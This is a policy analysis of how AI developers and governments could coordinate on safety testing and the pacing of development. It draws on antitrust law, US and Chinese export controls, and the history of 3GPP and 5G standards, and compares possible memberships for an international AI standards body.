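Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed an antitrust exemption in July, before Amodei's essay. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let AI companies share information about national security threats and about distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs. Its sponsors say price fixing would still be illegal. As Mills describes it, the bill covers information sharing, so it would offer little help to companies that wanted to limit how fast they progress.

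In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and argue that suitably structured safety talks can go ahead without one. Existing law leaves considerable room for a common test, especially in an open standards body. An exemption could also be hard to confine to safety. Companies allowed to discuss when models are safe to release will learn when their rivals plan to release theirs, and could use this knowledge to avoid competing.

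The case for an exemption is that legal uncertainty can stop useful cooperation as well as harmful agreements. A company's lawyers may advise against even a lawful meeting if losing a lawsuit could cost billions. The Justice Department can reduce the uncertainty by reviewing a plan in advance and saying whether it intends to sue, but that doesn't stop consumers or rivals from suing.

The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and the Attorney General must find that an agreement less restrictive of competition would not work. The government used this law in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A similar arrangement could let AI developers discuss a dangerous capability with officials present,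 and could expire after a year unless the government renewed it.

A limit on the pace of AI is better suited to legislation. If Congress sets the limit, each developer can comply without making an agreement with its rivals, and people outside the industry have a say in how strict it is. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators and limits on both AI's ability to improve itself and the overall pace of development. It also noted that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. But a recommendation, unlike a legal requirement, generally doesn't protect companies from antitrust claims.

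An American exemption wouldn't protect companies abroad. The EU could still fine developers that slowed down together with US government approval if their agreement broke EU law. Under that law, companies generally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify its restrictions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

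## National rivalry and membership

SAFA's three founders are all American companies, while Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download. Rules written without those developers would not cover a large part of the frontier. 3GPP has had American, Chinese, European, Japanese and Korean members for most of its history, and an Indian regional body since 2015. It kept these members even after the United States blacklisted Huawei, the largest contributor to 5G.

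### How rival countries share one process

Companies register with 3GPP through a regional body but speak and vote for themselves rather than in national delegations, so alliances often cross borders. In the 2016 argument over channel codes, the Chinese company Lenovo backed Qualcomm's preferred LDPC codes in one round and Huawei's preferred polar codes in another. When Chinese internet users noticed this in 2018, many called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its founder had to defend it in an open letter.

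Countries matter more in the Project Co-ordination Group, where the regional bodies vote. Japan has two votes there and the other countries and regions have one each, so neither the American nor the Chinese body can block a decision alone when all seven bodies take part.

In the technical groups, a country's voting strength depends on how many of its companies have joined. SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, counted 764 members from 45 countries and regions in October 2021. China had the most, with 185, or 24 percent. If every member had voted, the Chinese members voting together would have been 37 votes short of blocking a proposal under the 71 percent rule, but they could have blocked one at a meeting that many other members missed.

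### The split in 3G

This structure didn't prevent a split in 3G. 3GPP wrote the specifications for W-CDMA, which Europe and Japan preferred. A parallel body, 3GPP2, wrote the specifications for CDMA2000, which built on Qualcomm's technology. China had a third technology, TD-SCDMA, which the state-owned company Datang developed with Siemens of Germany. China hoped TD-SCDMA would reduce royalty payments to foreign companies and help Chinese manufacturers.

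3GPP added China's TD-SCDMA to its specifications as an option in 2001, which kept the Chinese work inside the shared process. The Chinese government licensed 3G in January 2009 and gave each of the country's three operators a different technology. China Mobile, the world's largest operator, got TD-SCDMA and struggled to find good phones for it. It began selling the iPhone in January 2014, more than four years after its smaller rival China Unicom, which used W-CDMA.

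The three families came together in 4G. 3GPP's LTE standard has one version for paired frequencies and another for a single frequency. The two are similar enough that one chip can handle both, so China could keep the kind of radio it had promoted without needing special phones. Verizon, which had built its American network on CDMA2000, chose LTE in 2007, and Qualcomm gave up its competing 4G technology a year later. Operators had a strong commercial reason to end the split, because a separate standard left them with fewer phone models to sell.

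### Who writes 5G

Chinese companies gained influence quickly after that. By SESEC's count, they held 17 percent of 3GPP's chair and vice-chair positions in 2012, 19 percent in 2017 and 36 percent in 2021. They had 20 positions in 2021, compared with 12 for the United States and seven for South Korea.

In a student thesis at Utrecht University, *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G*, Xu (2025) tried to measure the importance of each country's work as well as its volume. Xu trained a language model to sort the change requests for Release 18 into four levels of impact. Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson had the most influence among companies, and China led among countries, with strong contributions across most technical areas. American companies also contributed widely and focused on basic radio technology. Finland, Sweden and South Korea each relied on one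 or two large companies.

Xu also found that the United States had more influence through leadership positions than would be expected from its technical work, and interpreted this as a strategy of controlling procedure. Experience may partly explain the difference, since Baron and Kanevskaia found that 3GPP's chairs had typically attended for more than 12 years, and many Chinese companies arrived late. Xu's finding is compatible with SESEC's count, because the United States could hold fewer chairs than China and still hold many relative to its technical work.

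Patent figures also put China ahead, though companies declare more patents than are essential to the standard. In *US tech firms to remain involved with Huawei on 5G standards*, Perez and Chen reported a 2020 estimate that China had about 35 percent of declared 5G patents and the United States about 13 percent. But SESEC cites a ranking by patent impact that put Ericsson first and Huawei fifth.

No country supplies enough 5G technology to replace the others easily. American companies that left 3GPP would have to build products to a standard their Chinese and European rivals had written, while Chinese companies that left would lose their influence over the technology their export customers use.

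### What sanctions did to standards meetings

The United States tested this arrangement on 16 May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, a trade blacklist for organizations it considers a threat to US interests. American companies then needed a licence to give Huawei most of the technology that US export rules cover. Those rules also apply to spoken information, so an engineer could break them by answering a question in a meeting.

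The department kept changing its guidance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), it issued a temporary permission for work on 5G standards within a week of the listing. It withdrew the permission in August 2019, saying existing rules were sufficient. It also posted advice on how those rules applied, but later rescinded that advice.

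Standards bodies had to interpret the export rules themselves. IEEE (2019), the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, issued a statement about members from companies listed under those rules on 22 May and replaced it on 2 June. Between those dates, it barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. OIF, which writes specifications for optical networks, argued that anything members disclosed in its open activities counted as published and so fell outside the rules.

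Huawei could still attend 3GPP meetings, so the sanctions mainly restrained the Americans. A 2020 Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US Commerce Department said to be drafting rule*, describes US engineers sitting in silence while Huawei gained influence.

In June 2020 the Commerce Department again allowed companies to share lightly controlled technology with Huawei without a license, but only to develop a standard and not for commercial purposes (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage*). The exemption didn't cover other blacklisted companies, which sat on some of the same committees. The following year, Nokia temporarily stopped making technical contributions to the O-RAN Alliance, a newer group that writes specifications for mobile networks. Light Reading (2022) reported that Nokia appeared worried about three Chinese members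 under US restrictions.

In September 2022, the department extended the exemption to every company on the Entity List, but only for one kind of licence requirement. By July 2024, it had added over 400 companies to the list under other provisions. That month, a third rule, in the Federal Register (2024), removed qualifying standards work from the export rules altogether. Before that change, one organization had warned that its lawyers would probably keep it away from any meeting a listed company might attend.

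The department concluded that losing influence over standards would harm national security more than sharing low-level technology would. John Strand, a Danish telecom consultant, had sarcastically called the 2022 rule "great news" for the O-RAN Alliance's Chinese and Russian members. But one commenter on the rules pointed out that a company barred from a standards body might not tell it about security flaws. Similarly, an excluded Chinese AI developer that found a way around every large model's safeguards might not warn anyone outside China.

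An AI body could not rely on this exemption for its most important work. The exemption covers only lightly controlled technology and some encryption technology, and participants must have published the standard or intend to publish it. A test for biological-weapons risks could fail both conditions, because its questions would have to stay secret and the model might be under strict controls, as two of Anthropic's were in June 2026. American and Chinese developers could probably discuss a common format for test records, but an American who explained exactly how a controlled model had passed a test might need a licence.

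China may soon restrict its own developers in a similar way. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. A Chinese developer could therefore discuss a model it had published, but might need permission to explain unpublished methods. An international AI body would need exemptions from both governments, and the American exemption for telecom took five years to settle.

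### Three possible memberships

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards together. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would represent these countries or advise their national standards organizations. The first group is the ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI with the EU in May 2024, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The second either adds China to the first group or consists of the United States and China alone. The third is the membership of the existing ISO/IEC committee on AI, which had 39 participating countries and 26 observers.

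| Members | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All interested countries | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

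These ratings are Fort's judgments. Fort saw the groups as complementary, and suggested that the Seoul signatories could write a standard quickly and submit it to ISO and IEC later. That approach seems sensible for test methods but would work less well for thresholds, because countries that had no part in choosing an acceptable level of risk would have little reason to accept it.

The second group had a practical problem from the start, because the American institute had no clear Chinese counterpart. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that a Chinese AI Safety Network existed but had weak government links and no website in Chinese. A group with stronger government links, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. The American institute became CAISI that June, with more emphasis on national security and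 competitiveness.

Governments have since formed groups that don't match any of Fort's three. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). China proposed it, partly to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries.

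In September, another group of leaders called for mandatory pre-deployment testing, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave the number of countries as 21 the next day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) gave it as 26 by 25 September.

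The United States and China did not sign, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) identified their absence as the main doubt about the plan. The first list also lacked Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, all of which belong to Fort's first group. The countries that signed have few frontier developers but many customers. If they all required the same test before a model could go on sale, developers would have a commercial reason to pass it.

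President Trump told the UN General Assembly that Washington would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). American developers were more willing to cooperate. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed a way for states to check each other's compliance.

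China takes an active part in the global standards bodies. Its market regulator says the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also says that China and several other countries have drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI. This is the government's own count, and none of the examples given is a test for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Still, China's participation makes it unlikely that the country would refuse to work on AI standards altogether.

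Trust between American and Chinese developers is a harder problem. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique. After that accusation, American developers would be very unlikely to let Chinese committee members see thousands of answers from an unreleased model, even for a safety test.

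### Could a shared AI standard survive as 5G did?

Countries can share a standard without trusting each other's products. The United States and several allies kept Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks while using specifications that Huawei had helped write. Similarly, under a shared AI standard, American agencies could ban a Chinese model from government computers while their engineers used the same definitions and test methods as Chinese engineers.

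But even telecom's common process is under more strain than it was in 2019. In July 2026 the United States and 24 other countries launched a joint effort on 6G. India has since joined, according to The Pioneer's *India joins US-led initiative to develop secure 6G networks* (2026). *盯上6G？* (孙, 2026) quotes the US official in charge, who wants allies to cooperate on standards, research and market access. It also reports that the US government asked Qualcomm to help get at least three 6G devices ready for the Los Angeles Olympics in summer 2028, several months before 3GPP plans to freeze the 6G protocols.

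In October, two US senators warned that China could gain an advantage at the 2027 radio conference in Shanghai unless the administration quickly chose a leader for the American delegation (IANS, *US senators warn of China threat to 6G*, 2026). A week later, Tomás reported an industry analyst's concern that the 6G standard might split (*6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, 2026). It hasn't split so far, and the US and China both still work in 3GPP.

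Mobile standards have held together because a split would be expensive. Suppose a phone chip costs $1 billion to design and its maker expects to sell 500 million, so the design costs $2 a phone. If half the world adopted a different standard, the maker would have to either design a second chip, raising the cost to $4 a phone, or give up half its customers. AI developers face no comparable cost. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a separate Chinese safety test would cost them nothing.

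Chinese developers have more to lose from a split, because companies in the United States and many other countries use their open models. A rule like the one Hassabis proposed, which would eventually require every frontier model in the US market to pass a test, would give them a reason to help write the test. They would lose that reason if the US government planned to exclude Chinese models regardless of their results. An American rule would also be hard to enforce against a model that people can download from a foreign website.

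Safety tests can also reveal military capabilities, a problem that radio standards mostly avoid. A foreign army gains little from knowing a phone's maximum power, but a test of whether a model can break into a hardened network also measures its value as a weapon. When the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated network, it gave rival governments information about American offensive capability. Detailed results would reveal much more, including which defenses had failed. A government that planned to use a model for spying might not want anyone else to test it at all.

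The amount that rivals can safely share therefore depends on the material.

| What members would share | What a rival could learn | Who could realistically take part |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and the format of test records | Very little | Any country |
| Reports of serious accidents | That a model failed, and roughly how | The United States, China and other countries with frontier developers |
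| Methods of drawing out a model's full ability | How to get more from its own models | Close allies |
| Cyberattack tasks and detailed results | Which defenses a model can defeat | Government laboratories, and sometimes only one country's |

Each side would also need to know whether the other was complying, and the openness of Chinese models makes this easier for the United States. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing the company's cooperation, because anyone can download them. Chinese evaluators can't download the leading American models, so they would have to test them through an online service with its safeguards on, or send inspectors to California. China would probably want something in return for accepting that imbalance. Neither country could easily check models that the other had kept secret.

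American developers don't need to wait for China before they test their own models. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, and American ones begin testing every model for a month before release. If the Americans keep working on the next model during testing, each release comes a month late, so their lead falls to five months and stays there.

A limit on the pace of development would hurt them much more. If American progress slowed to half its speed and Chinese progress did not, a six-month lead would disappear in a year. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, because they would have weaker American models to learn from. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. An American government that accepted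 a limit on pace without China would be relying on distillation being the main reason.
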